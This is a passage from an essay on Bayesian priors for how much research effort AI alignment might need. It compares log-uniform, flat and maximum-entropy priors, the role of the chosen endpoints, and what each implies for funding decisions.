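Strict scale invariance also conflicts with the rule that probabilities add up to 1, so no probability distribution can satisfy it. Suppose the range from 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years has probability p. Invariance gives the same probability to every other order of magnitude, and there are infinitely many of them, extending upwards without limit and downwards towards zero. If p is positive, the total exceeds 1 once enough orders of magnitude are included, which takes 101 of them if p is 1%. If p is zero, the total is zero.

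The 1/D weighting over all positive values is an improper prior, meaning that its total weight is infinite. Statisticians routinely use such priors, on the condition that every possible observation turns the prior into a proper posterior, with a total weight of 1, according to the notes from Duke University. Repeated measurements usually do this for a standard error. If the readings are scattered over a few millimetres, the typical error is very unlikely to be a thousandth of a millimetre or a kilometre. The data leave so little weight at both ends of the range that the total becomes finite.

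If alignment is still unsolved after 10,000 researcher-years, D must be above 10,000, but the failure does not favor any value above 10,000 over another. It removes the infinite weight near zero and leaves the infinite weight above 10,000. The weight between 10,000 and any higher total y is proportional to ln(y/10,000), which is finite. Since the weight above y is infinite, the chance of success by y is zero. Someone who reasoned from the uncut prior would therefore conclude that no finite amount of research had any chance of success, and further failures would not change her mind.

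She could escape only with evidence that becomes less likely as D increases, such as partial results that researchers would be unlikely to have obtained if the problem were enormous. The threshold model has no partial results, so the first evidence that puts any upper limit on D is the solution itself.

A critic raised a version of this complaint against Jeffreys, objecting that his rule gives zero probability to a quantity lying between any two fixed values, as if the quantity could only be zero or infinite. Jeffreys replied that if someone knows nothing about a quantity that could be anywhere in an infinite range, finding it between two arbitrary values would be a remarkable coincidence. If the two values come from previous information, then something was already known about the quantity, and the prior should reflect it.

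The reply may satisfy a statistician who is about to collect good measurements, but it does not help someone deciding whether to fund research now. She wants to know the chance that D lies between 10,000 and 40,000 researcher-years because the field might do that much work before a deadline. She will have no measurements before she decides, so she has to use what she knows about the scale of D to get a probability above zero.

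### Cutting off the ends

The obvious remedy is to give no weight to values of D below a or above b and rescale the rest to total 1, which turns the 1/D weighting into the log-uniform prior. This prior is no longer scale-invariant, because multiplying D by c moves the range from a–b to ca–cb. The density is still 1/(D ln(b/a)) wherever the old and new ranges overlap, since cb/ca equals b/a. Outside the overlap, one prior has positive density where the other has zero.

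A natural measure of the disagreement is the share of probability that must move to turn one prior into the other. For the log-uniform prior, this share is ln(c)/ln(b/a), capped at 100%. The table compares it with the share for the planner's prior, whose probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each band.

| D multiplied by | Probability that moves, log-uniform | Probability that moves, 20/30/30/20 |
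|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 9% |
| 10 | 25% | 30% |
| 100 | 50% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 80% |

When D is multiplied by ten, any prior confined to this range must move at least a quarter of its probability, because four such steps carry the range clear of its original position and so move all of it. The log-uniform prior moves exactly a quarter, so no other prior can do better. The planner's prior moves 30%, which is nearly as good. Exact invariance would require her to give up her percentages, but no prior on this range can achieve it. Changing them could at best reduce the 30% to 25%, and it is hard to see why that should outweigh any reason she has for thinking the middle of the range more likely.

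The usual defence of the truncated prior is that invariance need only hold approximately and over a limited range. Jaynes held that the argument still applies within the range over which people are actually ignorant, and that the prior must have the 1/D form there. Modern textbooks include this qualification from the start. For example, *Assigning probabilities (I)*, Nuclear TALENT's lecture notes for physicists, states that the invariance equation holds approximately within an allowed range if nothing in the prior information breaks the symmetry.

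Settling for invariance over a limited range has a precedent in statistics. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) addresses a conflict between Bayesian and frequentist hypothesis tests that grows with the amount of data. A scale-invariant prior would make the Bayesian comparison independent of the sample size, but it is improper. The truncated version only delays the dependence on sample size, though the paper suggests this delay could still be useful in practice.

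Approximate invariance supports a locally flat prior but not much more, because small departures from invariance compound. Suppose the planner accepts that doubling D makes almost no difference to what she knows, and allows each doubling to be at most 10% more probable than the one before. If the probability rises by 10% at each of the 13.3 doublings in the running example, the density on a logarithmic scale is about three and a half times as high at the top of the range as at the bottom, so her prior is far from flat overall.

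Jaynes preferred to treat the 1/D weighting as a "pre-prior", a baseline to which people add whatever they know, rather than as anyone's belief. They choose the distribution that agrees with their information and otherwise assumes as little as possible, as measured by its entropy relative to the baseline. If the planner knows only that D lies between a and b, this method gives her the log-uniform prior. If she instead knows only the mean and variance of log D, it gives her a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. On this account, she can keep a prior with more weight in the middle if she has information to support it.

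Jeffreys also argued that cutting off the ends of the prior makes a negligible difference when the data favor a value well inside the limits. Alignment does not meet this condition, because after 10,000 researcher-years without success, all the values from 10,000 up to b are still possible. The upper limit therefore still affects every probability the planner calculates.

Approximate invariance is most useful for comparing one stretch of work with the next. In the example with a deadline, the field completes at most two more doublings, which a log-uniform prior makes equally likely to contain the solution. The second doubling would be about 1.4 times as likely as the first to contain it if the true exponent were 0.5, and about 0.7 times as likely if it were 1.5. A funder comparing early work with later work could therefore treat the two as equal without a large error. Her estimate of the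 chance that either doubling succeeds could still be far off, since the chance for the first is 1.4% with an exponent of 0.5 and 30% with an exponent of 1.5.

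## The argument from ignorance, and the choice of what to measure

A planner who doubts the reasoning about scale can reach the same prior more directly. Suppose she has no reason to think that D lies in one of the four orders of magnitude from 1,000 to 10 million researcher-years rather than another. The principle of indifference is to give equal probability to possibilities one has no reason to choose between, so she gives each order of magnitude 25%. If she also has no reason to favor either half of each one on a logarithmic scale, or either half of those halves, and so on, she ends up with the log-uniform prior.

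People still reason this way about things they find hard to estimate. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) asks what fraction of civilisations like ours, among those that survive, go on to achieve a mostly great future. Spreading belief evenly over the fractions would make a fraction below 1 in 10,000 about a thousand times less plausible than one between 45% and 55%, which the essay treats as overconfident. One of its models therefore spreads belief evenly over the orders of magnitude of the odds, between two bounds that seem reasonable. This indifference is only a starting point, however. The essay's final distribution rests on judgement and puts most of its weight near zero.

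The same thing can happen with D. A planner who finds the extremes even slightly harder to believe than the middle does not meet the condition of having "no reason to choose", so she can keep her 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% without breaking the rule.

### The 30% condition

Cotton-Barratt's argument for local flatness, in his article for the Global Priorities Project, requires weaker assumptions. The planner need only give no factor-of-ten range of total effort more than a 30% probability, and be uncertain enough that her probability distribution is smooth on a logarithmic scale. He adds that the distribution should have a single peak, unless people have several distinct ideas for solving the problem.

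A bell curve shows how far the flat stretch extends. Suppose the base-ten logarithm of D follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, measured in orders of magnitude. The most probable factor-of-ten range is the one centred on the peak, and its probability is

2Φ(0.5/σ) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. This comes to 30% when σ is 1.3, so any narrower bell curve fails the condition. The density of a bell curve drops to half its peak at 1.18σ on either side. With σ at 1.3, it therefore stays within a factor of two of the peak for about three orders of magnitude, which hold 76% of the probability. If the peak is at 100,000 researcher-years, this stretch runs from about 3,000 to 3.4 million.

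Other shapes stay near their peak over a narrower range. For example, a curve that falls exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak along the logarithmic scale can also meet the 30% condition, but it stays within a factor of two of its peak for only 1.9 orders of magnitude.

The position of the peak matters more. Someone who thinks alignment is probably extremely hard might centre the same bell curve on 10 million researcher-years. Her curve still passes the 30% test, but its density on the logarithmic scale rises by a factor of 2.6 between 10,000 and 40,000, so she considers the solution considerably more likely to fall in the second of the next two doublings than in the first. The test limits how tall, and therefore how narrow, the curve can be, but it doesn't stop the curve from being steep far from its peak.

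The condition also doesn't distinguish the log-uniform prior from similar priors. The log-uniform prior passes with 25% in each order of magnitude, and the planner's 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% passes at exactly the limit. Cotton-Barratt intends the test for what someone would have believed before the work began, since even the log-uniform prior would fail it after 10,000 researcher-years without success, when each remaining order of magnitude gets 33%. This makes the test awkward to apply today, because a planner has to work out how hard she would have thought alignment was in 2001 without letting what has happened since affect her answer.

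### Weak arguments and a broad prior

The most direct application of this reasoning to alignment is in a comment. *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2014) recommends that safety research concentrate on fast takeoffs, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months, weeks or days. As with an early deadline, less safety work would be done in total, so extra work should matter more. In 2017 a reader asked whether this depends on how optimistic one is about solving alignment in each scenario, and linked to a curve that was apparently steepest in the middle.

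The unsigned reply is probably Cotton-Barratt's. The writer allowed for an adjustment, but only a modest one. He considered none of the arguments so far about the problem's likely difficulty very robust, so he recommended "a somewhat broad prior over possible difficulties". He found the reader's curve plausible if its horizontal axis was logarithmic. If the axis was linear, he thought a well-founded belief of that shape would require a very good understanding of what the problem is, and justified confidence in that understanding.

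The choice of axis changes where extra work is most valuable. On a logarithmic axis, the running total of the bell curve centred on 100,000 researcher-years, with a standard deviation of 1.3 orders of magnitude, is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 100,000. At 10,000 the curve is 74% as steep, but one extra researcher-year is ten times as large a share of the work already done. That year is therefore about seven times as likely to be decisive at 10,000 as at 100,000. Someone who drew the same S on an ordinary axis would conclude that the best time to add effort was still far off.

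The comment supports only a broad prior, and the word "somewhat" suggests that its writer didn't have a particular shape in mind. Its premise is also a judgement about the arguments available in 2017, and would have to be revised if anyone found stronger evidence about alignment's difficulty.

### Maximum entropy

A more formal way to turn ignorance into a distribution is to maximise entropy. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, describes this as one of two principles for assigning probabilities without frequency data. The other is his method of transformation groups. The entropy of a set of probabilities p is −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. It is highest when all the probabilities are equal and zero when one possibility is certain.

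The log-uniform prior over the four orders of magnitude has an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four possibilities. The planner's prior has 1.97 bits, so by this measure she claims almost no extra knowledge. The flat prior on researcher-years, with 90% of its probability in the top order of magnitude, has only 0.52 bits.

But the result depends on how one divides the range. Suppose she cuts it into four pieces of equal width instead, each of about 2.5 million researcher-years. The flat prior now has the maximum entropy of 2 bits, while the log-uniform prior puts 85% of its probability in the lowest piece and has an entropy of 0.84 bits. The log-uniform prior therefore seems less presumptuous only to someone who already thinks in orders of magnitude rather than researcher-years. Critics can fairly object that the argument assumes the logarithmic scale it is supposed to justify.

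Jaynes's own version does not escape this, because his 1/D baseline comes from the argument from scale invariance. Even with that baseline, the prior depends on what the planner claims to know:

| What she knows about the logarithm of D | Maximum-entropy prior on D |
|---|---|
| Its lowest and highest possible values | Log-uniform |
| Its mean and variance, with no limits | Log-normal |
| Its lowest possible value and its mean | Pareto |

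Under a log-normal prior, the logarithm of D follows a bell curve. Nobody knows the mean, variance or highest possible value of that logarithm, so a planner's claim to be ignorant doesn't determine which row she is in.

Two numbers that look like endpoints can easily belong in the second row. The course notes *Choosing priors* recommend starting from an absurdly low value and moving up until one would no longer bet everything that the truth is higher, then working down from an absurdly high value in the same way. The notes then fit a bell curve to the logarithm, with 95% of the probability between the two values and a standard deviation of a quarter of the distance between them. If the planner arrives at 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years this way, her standard deviation is one order of magnitude. The central factor of ten then has a 38% chance of containing D, so she fails Cotton-Barratt's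 test, which a log-uniform prior with the same two numbers as hard limits passes.

### Chords, cubes and researcher-years

The problem of where to cut the range is an example of an old objection to the principle of indifference. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/2 if every distance from the centre to the chord is equally likely, 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are equally likely to be anywhere on the circumference, and 1/4 if its midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle.

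The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives a simpler example in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that a cube's edge is shorter than 1 cm. Indifference over length gives 1/2. But such a cube also has a face area below 1 cm², where the maximum is 4 cm², and a volume below 1 cm³, where the maximum is 8 cm³. Indifference over area therefore gives 1/4, and indifference over volume gives 1/8. The three descriptions fit exactly the same cubes, and someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no grounds for preferring one of them.

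A flat prior on D is fully subject to the cube problem. Suppose progress on alignment grows as the square root of effort, so that researchers must do four times the work to get twice as far. The range in the running example is then 31.6 to 3,162 units of progress, and 10,000 researcher-years corresponds to 100 units. A flat prior over effort gives a 0.09% chance that 10,000 researcher-years is enough, while a flat prior over progress gives 2.2%, about 24 times as much.

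The log-uniform prior gives 25% both times. If progress equals effort raised to some power k, its logarithm is k times the logarithm of effort. The chance of success by z becomes

k ln(z/a) / (k ln(b/a)),

and k cancels. In the chapter *Indifference*, van Fraassen makes the same check on cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm. The chance that the edge is below 2 cm is 0.631, whether he applies the logarithmic rule to length or to area, and he calls this a real success. It matters for alignment too, because people disagree about how quickly returns to research diminish. As long as the relation is a power law, a planner with a log-uniform prior doesn't have to settle that disagreement before stating her probabilities.

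Van Fraassen credits Peter Milne with showing that the rule fails when converting one quantity into another involves addition. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. If the share of water is log-uniform, the chance that at least half the liquid is water is 0.267. If the ratio of wine to water is log-uniform, the chance is 0.5. The answers differ because converting the ratio into the share involves adding the two amounts, and log-uniform distributions are preserved under multiplication by a constant but not under addition.

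The planner faces the same difficulty in choosing whether to measure total or remaining effort. Suppose she is sure that alignment needs at least 1,000 more researcher-years beyond the 10,000 already spent. If the total is log-uniform up to 10 million, the chance that fewer than 10,000 more researcher-years will be enough is about 9%. If the remaining effort is log-uniform over the same possibilities, the chance is 25%.

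Part of this disagreement is about whether past work counts. If nine tenths of it was irrelevant, the field has done only 1,000 researcher-years of relevant work, and another 10,000 would multiply that elevenfold. A log-uniform prior on the total then gives a 26% chance of success, close to the figure for remaining effort. The threshold model treats all earlier work as progress toward D, which favours measuring the total, but the planner can't infer from ignorance alone that this is true of alignment.

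### Jaynes's reply to Bertrand

Jaynes thought that critics had drawn the wrong lesson from Bertrand. He agreed that being indifferent between events is dangerous, because intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally possible, but he proposed being indifferent between problems instead. Bertrand did not say how large the circle was or where it lay, so if his question has an answer, that answer must stay the same when someone changes the circle's size or position slightly. Only the distribution that gives the answer 1/2 meets this condition. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a circle 5 inches across, and the results of 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction.

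This success doesn't carry over to D. A person tossing straws from a standing position lacks the skill to favour one small circle over its neighbour, and Jaynes relied on that to connect his distribution with how the straws actually land. Alignment has only one value of D, and no process generates many such values whose frequencies we could count.

Jaynes also conceded that the method can impose more requirements than any distribution can satisfy, and suggested that the wine-and-water problem may do this because it leaves so much unspecified. The planner can run into the same problem. If she claims not to know the scale of D, her density must be proportional to 1/D. If she also claims not to know where to start counting, because she can't say how much past work was relevant, her density must keep its form when she adds a constant to D. Only a flat density does that, so no density can meet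 both requirements.

Norton proves a more general result. If all we know about a quantity x is that it lies between 0 and 1, then replacing x with 1 − x or with 1 − √(2x − x²) gives a description indistinguishable from the original, but no probability density keeps its form under both changes. Norton points out that Jaynes's last book omits his admission about wine and water and instead dismisses "complete initial ignorance" as too vague to define a problem. If that is right, the planner needs to know something about D before the method can give her a prior, and that knowledge has to come from outside the method.

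### Effort or calendar time

The choice of variable matters in practice because many people think about alignment in years. If the field grows at a steady rate, total effort grows exponentially with time, so a prior that is log-uniform over effort is not log-uniform over years.

Suppose cumulative effort grows by 25% a year, a rate between Dearnaley's two growth paths. It then grows tenfold every ln 10/ln 1.25 = 10.3 years and reaches 10 million researcher-years in about 31 years. Because effort grows by the same ratio each year, a log-uniform prior on effort makes the solution equally likely to come in any of those 31 years, with a third of the probability in the first 10.3.

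Someone else might say she has no idea, even roughly, how many years alignment takes, and put a log-uniform prior on years. Counting from 2001, the field has worked for 25 years without success, and it would reach the top of the range after about 56. The chance of a solution in the next 10.3 years is then ln(35.3/25)/ln(56/25), or 43%.

| Prior, given no success so far | Solved within 5 years | Solved within 10.3 years |
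|---|---|---|
| Flat over researcher-years | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Log-uniform over researcher-years | 16% | 33% |
| Log-uniform over years since 2001 | 23% | 43% |
| Log-uniform over years since 1950 | 19% | 37% |

The last row starts the count in 1950, the year of Alan Turing's paper on whether machines can think. The difficulty of alignment gives no reason to prefer either starting date, yet the choice changes the answer by six percentage points. Measuring effort reduces this problem because zero effort is a real starting point, even if people disagree about which work to include.

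Van Fraassen argues from symmetry that the logarithmic rule suits quantities with a natural zero, such as volume or absolute temperature, and that an even spread suits quantities without one. Dates have no natural zero, so by this rule someone ignorant about the date of a solution should spread her probability evenly over the calendar. With 25% annual growth, this gives exactly the log-uniform prior on effort. Ignorance about the date and ignorance about the effort therefore lead to the same prior, which a defender of the prior can count in its favour.

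But they agree only while growth is exponential. If the field stayed at the 1,100 people in McAleese's count, it would need about 82 years to go from 10,000 to 100,000 researcher-years. An even spread over calendar years would then be the same as a flat prior over researcher-years, which would put the chance of a solution in those 82 years at 0.9%.

This is a good reason to express ignorance as a prior over effort and then work out what that implies for dates. Funders can change how fast the field grows, but under the threshold model they cannot change D by hiring more people. A prior over dates mixes the difficulty of the problem with a forecast of budgets. The reason is weaker for anyone who thinks researchers can't do the decisive work until they have more capable AI systems to study. On that view, some of the delay is time spent waiting for those systems, which extra staff would not shorten,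 so the problem's difficulty includes calendar time as well as effort.

The gap between 33% and 43% is also small compared with the gap between either figure and 0.9%. On a logarithmic scale of effort, the prior over years since 2001 falls by a factor of only 2.2 across three orders of magnitude. Both priors are close enough to flat for comparing one doubling with the next. But the planner's ignorance gives no reason to prefer 33% or 43% over the other.

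### Ratios and Benford's law

Defenders of the logarithmic scale can answer that difficulty varies by ratios. People say that one research problem is ten times harder than another, and rarely that it is 90,000 researcher-years harder. An error of 5,000 researcher-years is serious if D is 10,000 and trivial if D is 5 million, but a forecast that is off by a factor of three seems about equally bad in both cases.

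This is a sound reason to draw the curve on a logarithmic axis and to expect it to be smooth there, but it doesn't determine how high the curve is at each point. A bell curve, a gentle slope and a box can all describe a quantity that varies by ratios.

One might also ask why we should take the logarithm only once. If D were uncertain by thousands of orders of magnitude, it might seem natural to spread belief evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm. In the running example, this would give the four orders of magnitude 34%, 26%, 22% and 18%. The defender has a better answer here. The logarithm of D has no natural zero, because its value depends on the unit. Counting in researcher-months instead of researcher-years would therefore change the 34% to 32%, although nothing about alignment had changed. With a single logarithm, the percentages would stay the same whichever unit we used.

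Another reply relies on Benford's law, under which the leading digit of many naturally occurring numbers is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d). About 30% of these numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Cotton-Barratt mentions the law in passing as roughly true of the broad distributions he has in mind. The log-uniform prior satisfies it exactly in the running example. Under the flat prior, each of the nine digits has about an 11% chance of coming first.

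The law does count against some alternatives. If the density of D fell as 1/√D, only 19% of values would begin with a 1, and if it fell as 1/D^1.5, 43% would. But the planner's prior, which spreads belief evenly on a logarithmic scale within each order of magnitude, gives the same 30.1% as the log-uniform prior. So does the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3 orders of magnitude, to several decimal places. Leading digits don't show how many numbers fall in each order of magnitude, which the planner needs to know.

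The law also describes collections of numbers, and D is a single number. To apply it, someone would have to treat alignment as one draw from a large class of research problems and find out how much effort those problems took to solve. With that data, they could look at the amounts of effort directly and ignore the first digits.

### Whether ignorance fixes any distribution

The blog post *Simplicity and indifference* says the hard part of the principle of indifference is explaining what makes two alternatives similar enough to deserve equal probability. Norton thinks it is a mistake to look for such an explanation. He considers the principle nearly a platitude, since someone with no reason to distinguish two possibilities should not believe one more than the other. He attributes the contradictions to the added assumption that a state of belief must be a probability distribution.

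Norton's alternative is to assign a single degree of belief, which he calls ignorance, to every claim that might be true or false. A planner who is completely ignorant about D believes that D is between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years to the same degree that she believes it is between 1,000 and 1 million, although the second range contains the first. Probabilities can't represent this attitude, because the probability of a range is the sum of the probabilities of its parts. Norton therefore considers every prior, including those that statisticians call ignorance priors, to express partial ignorance at best. For example, giving 25% to each order of magnitude assumes that orders of magnitude are the right parts to divide the range into.

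This is a convincing description of knowing nothing, but it is little use to a funder, who has to compare costs with expected benefits and so needs a probability of success.

Defenders of imprecise probability try to keep the arithmetic of probability, but they represent a person's belief by a set of distributions, so her probability for a claim is a range rather than one number. *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference* traces the idea through work by Levi, van Fraassen, Walley and others, though it argues for indifference and against imprecise credences.

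Using a range of probabilities does not make indifference useful in its full form. Suppose the planner gives each of the four orders of magnitude the same range, from l to u. She is equally ignorant about whether D is above or below 1 million, so she gives both possibilities that range too. But the three orders of magnitude below 1 million each have a probability of at least l, so their total is at least 3l, and the lower end of their range can equal l only if l is zero. Then u must be 100%, because if D has no chance of being below 1 million, it is certain to be above. Her probability for every interval of D then runs from 0 to 100%, which gives a funder no guidance.

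A smaller set of priors is more useful, but ignorance gives no basis for choosing its size. In the earlier example, a funder can raise the field's total at the deadline from 25,000 to 40,000 researcher-years. She might keep the running example's endpoints and admit every density that falls as a power of D, with an exponent between 0.5 and 1.5. After 10,000 researcher-years without success, the chance that alignment is solved by the deadline only because of the extra work would then range from 1.4% to 13.7%, with the log-uniform prior giving 6.8%. If she also admits the flat prior, the lower end drops to 0.15%.

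With the narrower set, she can go ahead if a one-point gain in the chance of success would justify the cost, because every prior in the set gives a larger gain. If she needs five points, some priors in the set give less than that and others more, so she has to find evidence about the exponent or decide on some other basis. A funder who used only the log-uniform prior would estimate a gain of 6.8 points and fund the work.

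## How much the endpoints decide

The 6.8-point figure depends on setting the upper endpoint, b, at 10 million researcher-years, a round number rather than a measurement. The funder would have estimated a gain of 10.2 points with b at 1 million and 4.1 points with b at 1 billion. A critic can fairly complain that she picked a and b by hand and that the rest was arithmetic. The complaint is more or less serious depending on which endpoint the critic means and what the funder wants to calculate.

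### The lower endpoint

The lower endpoint, a, matters a good deal before any work begins. If the upper endpoint, b, is 10 million researcher-years, the chance that 10,000 will be enough is 40% if a is 100, 25% if a is 1,000 and 9% if a is 5,000. After 10,000 researcher-years without success, a drops out of the calculation, so decisions no longer depend on whether alignment could have taken only a few hundred researcher-years.

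This holds only if the field's effort has already passed the lower endpoint, a. A commenter on Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives the example of a COVID vaccine. When the disease emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but going from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not have gotten one to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have. The lower endpoint was far above the money already spent.

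A funder might think the same about alignment. If she is sure it needs at least 30,000 researcher-years, she sees no chance of a solution by 25,000 and a 5% chance by 40,000, so the extra work adds 5 percentage points instead of 6.8. If she is sure it needs at least 50,000, the extra work adds nothing to the chance of a solution before the deadline, whatever she thinks about b.

### The upper endpoint, quantity by quantity

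If 10,000 researcher-years of work have not solved alignment, and that total exceeds the lower endpoint a, only the upper endpoint b is still open to dispute. The choice of b affects every probability the funder calculates, but some much more than others.

| Upper endpoint b | Solved by 100,000 | Next doubling succeeds | Gain from reaching 40,000 instead of 25,000 | Median of D | Mean of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
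| 100,000 | 100% | 30% | 20.4 points | 32,000 | 39,000 |
| 1 million | 50% | 15% | 10.2 points | 100,000 | 215,000 |
| 10 million | 33% | 10% | 6.8 points | 316,000 | 1.4 million |
| 1 billion | 20% | 6% | 4.1 points | 3.2 million | 87 million |

Between the top and bottom rows, b rises by a factor of 10,000. The chance that the next doubling succeeds falls only by a factor of five, because it is inversely proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left, which rises from one to five. The median grows with the square root of b, so it rises by a factor of 100. The mean grows almost in proportion to b. Raising b a hundredfold, from 10 million to 1 billion, multiplies the mean by 60.

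The critic is therefore right about anyone who wants the expected total effort needed to solve alignment, because an answer of 87 million researcher-years depends almost entirely on the choice of b. The critic has a weaker case against someone deciding on the next few years of funding. If the funder needs a gain of five points to justify the cost, she should go ahead for any b below about 120 million. If one point is enough, she should go ahead unless b exceeds 10²⁴, which is more researcher-years than today's world population could supply in a hundred trillion years.

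Replacing any of these ranges with a single best guess also changes the result much more than switching between the ranges does. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) applies the same bounded log-uniform prior to problems such as alignment and warns against relying on a single guess. A funder who was certain that D is 30,000 would expect the extra work to raise the chance of success from zero to 100%. Cotton-Barratt replied that a single guess can also make extra work look worse than it is. A funder who was certain that D is 316,000 would expect no gain, although 316,000 is the median of a prior under which she would expect a gain of 6.8 percentage points. Finm's essay calls the prior's shape almost certainly wrong and uses it as a local approximation.

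### Comparisons in which b cancels

Some conclusions don't depend on b. An extra researcher-year at 25,000 researcher-years is, judged in advance, ten times as likely to be decisive as one at 250,000, whether b is 1 million or 1 billion. This is because ln(b/a) cancels when one density is divided by the other. Cotton-Barratt's comparison of early and late deadlines uses only this ratio, so disputing the endpoints doesn't affect it.

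The ratio does depend on b if the funder judges the value of each researcher-year when the field reaches it, because by then she knows that the earlier work did not succeed. If b is 1 million, the next researcher-year is worth 5 times as much after 10,000 unsuccessful researcher-years as after 100,000. The ratio is 6.7 if b is 10 million and 8 if b is 1 billion.

Researchers who study the origin of life have a similar problem, because they want to know how readily life arises and have only the Earth to go on. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) compares priors that are flat on the rate at which life appears, on the inverse of that rate, and on its logarithm. It traces the conclusion of an earlier analysis to an unstated flat prior rather than to the early appearance of life. *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics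 Perspective* (2018) uses a log-uniform prior between a lowest and a highest rate. Because nobody can settle the absolute answer without knowing the correct prior, it studies how much new information would change the answer. A funder can similarly ask which of two grants is better and leave open how good either one is, unless she also has to decide whether to fund alignment research at all.

### Two artefacts of a hard limit

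If the upper endpoint b is fixed, success looks more and more likely as total effort approaches b without a solution. In the running example, after 5 million researcher-years of failure, the prior implies that the next doubling is certain to succeed. Most people would instead conclude that the problem is harder than they thought, but the prior can't represent this because it assigns no probability to values above b.

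The main framework in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report on when AI might match human abilities in general, can treat each 1% increase in total researcher-years as having a constant but unknown chance of success. Each failure is evidence that this chance is low, so the estimate for the next 1% falls. The report also considers a log-uniform prior over the computation needed, from 10²¹ operations (roughly what a human brain does in two weeks) to 10⁴¹ (an estimate for all the nervous systems in the history of animal evolution). Under that prior, the estimated chance of success for the next 1% increase in computation rises after each failure. The report considers the log-uniform prior more appropriate for someone who thinks success is very likely before the upper limit.

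The upper limit in that case has some support, since evolution did produce general intelligence, but the report still leaves a 20% probability that the requirement is higher. Alignment has no such precedent, because nobody knows of a process that has aligned a superintelligent system with a known amount of effort. A planner who similarly keeps 20% for values of D above 10 million gets a 7.5% chance of success in the next doubling now, and 23% instead of 100% after 5 million researcher-years of failure. She still has to choose the 20%, but she no longer treats her guess about b as certain.

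Raising the upper endpoint b lowers the probability of every doubling that researchers might actually carry out, because the prior is spread over more orders of magnitude. That probability approaches zero as b grows without limit. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) runs into the same problem with the time that life takes to appear. A prior that is flat on the logarithm of that time gives no usable posterior without an upper limit.

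However, the chance that the next doubling of effort solves alignment falls extremely slowly as b rises. To bring it down to 1%, the planner would have to raise b to about 10³⁴ researcher-years. Caution about how hard alignment might be won't lead her to a limit that high, so she would have to refuse to name one, which leaves her with the improper prior.

### Kwa's limits on the chance per doubling

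If most research problems have similar chances of being solved per doubling of effort, the choice of b may not do much harm. Kwa argues for a limit on how much these chances vary, using the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which people use to compare causes that might deserve more money. In this framework, tractability is the expected fraction of a problem solved by doubling the resources spent on it. For an all-or-nothing problem, this is the chance of solving it per doubling.

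Kwa assumes logarithmic returns, with a baseline 10% chance of success per doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, for a 10% chance of success. He thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are more tractable than that, including founding a Mars colony and proving the Riemann hypothesis. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by doubling resources once, and important problems that tractable rarely stay unsolved. Most problems should therefore lie between 1% and 100% per doubling.

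For alignment, a thousand times the resources means going from 10,000 to 10 million researcher-years. Kwa's lower limit therefore assumes at least a 10% chance that alignment needs less than 10 million researcher-years. In the running example that chance is 100%, so many people who reject the example could still accept Kwa's premise. But the premise is a judgement about how large D might be. Someone who gives 5% instead of 10% gets half a percent per doubling, and the argument gives her no reason to change her estimate.

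As a defence of the log-uniform prior, Kwa's argument also proves less than the formula does. The four values of b in the table keep the chance per doubling between 6% and 30%, but Kwa's range is much wider. The extra work before the deadline gains the funder 0.7 points at 1% per doubling and 20 points at 30%, so she could accept Kwa's argument and still not know whether to pay for the work. The argument is more useful to people who accept logarithmic returns over the next few doublings but don't want to commit to a log-uniform prior with specific endpoints.

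Commenters disagreed about the lower limit. One imagined a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem of unknown difficulty without solving it. The commenter thought the student should put the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours above 1%, and would need a strong indication of difficulty to go below 3%. Another answered that a student who could not get hints or learn anything new might well have used up every available method. In a later reply, a commenter conceded that the chance could easily fall below 1% for some kinds of problem, but thought a whole academic field working on alignment was less likely to get stuck than one student.

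Kwa excludes problems that nobody has a plan to attack, such as teleportation. Alignment might be one of them. According to another commenter, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on alignment for many years, saw no promising way to attack the core of the problem. A researcher who agrees can accept the rule but deny that it applies to alignment.

*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 guide to rough calculations in this framework, describes how the rule can mislead people who redefine a problem. Suppose someone adds neglected and nearly hopeless goals to a cause, making a full solution 1,000 times as valuable. If the rule allows tractability to fall by at most a factor of 100, extra money looks ten times as valuable as before, although it will pay for the same work.

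A log-uniform prior makes this mistake easier because the chance of success depends only weakly on b. Suppose the planner switches from Carlsmith's standard to permanent security against loss of control, decides that this is worth 1,000 times as much, and raises b from 10 million to 10 billion to allow for the extra difficulty. The chance that the next doubling succeeds falls only from 10% to 5%, so the doubling looks 500 times as valuable. Her error is to leave a unchanged even though the problem has changed. If the stricter standard can't be met with less than a million researcher-years, going from 10,000 to 20,000 has no chance of meeting it.

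### Ways to choose b

One approach is to set the upper endpoint, b, at the size of the largest research effort people have ever completed, with the Apollo programme as an obvious candidate. Completed efforts show that people can solve problems of that size, but they don't rule out larger problems, because a list of successes leaves out every problem that needed more work than anyone could supply. The largest success is therefore better evidence for how low b could reasonably be than for how high.

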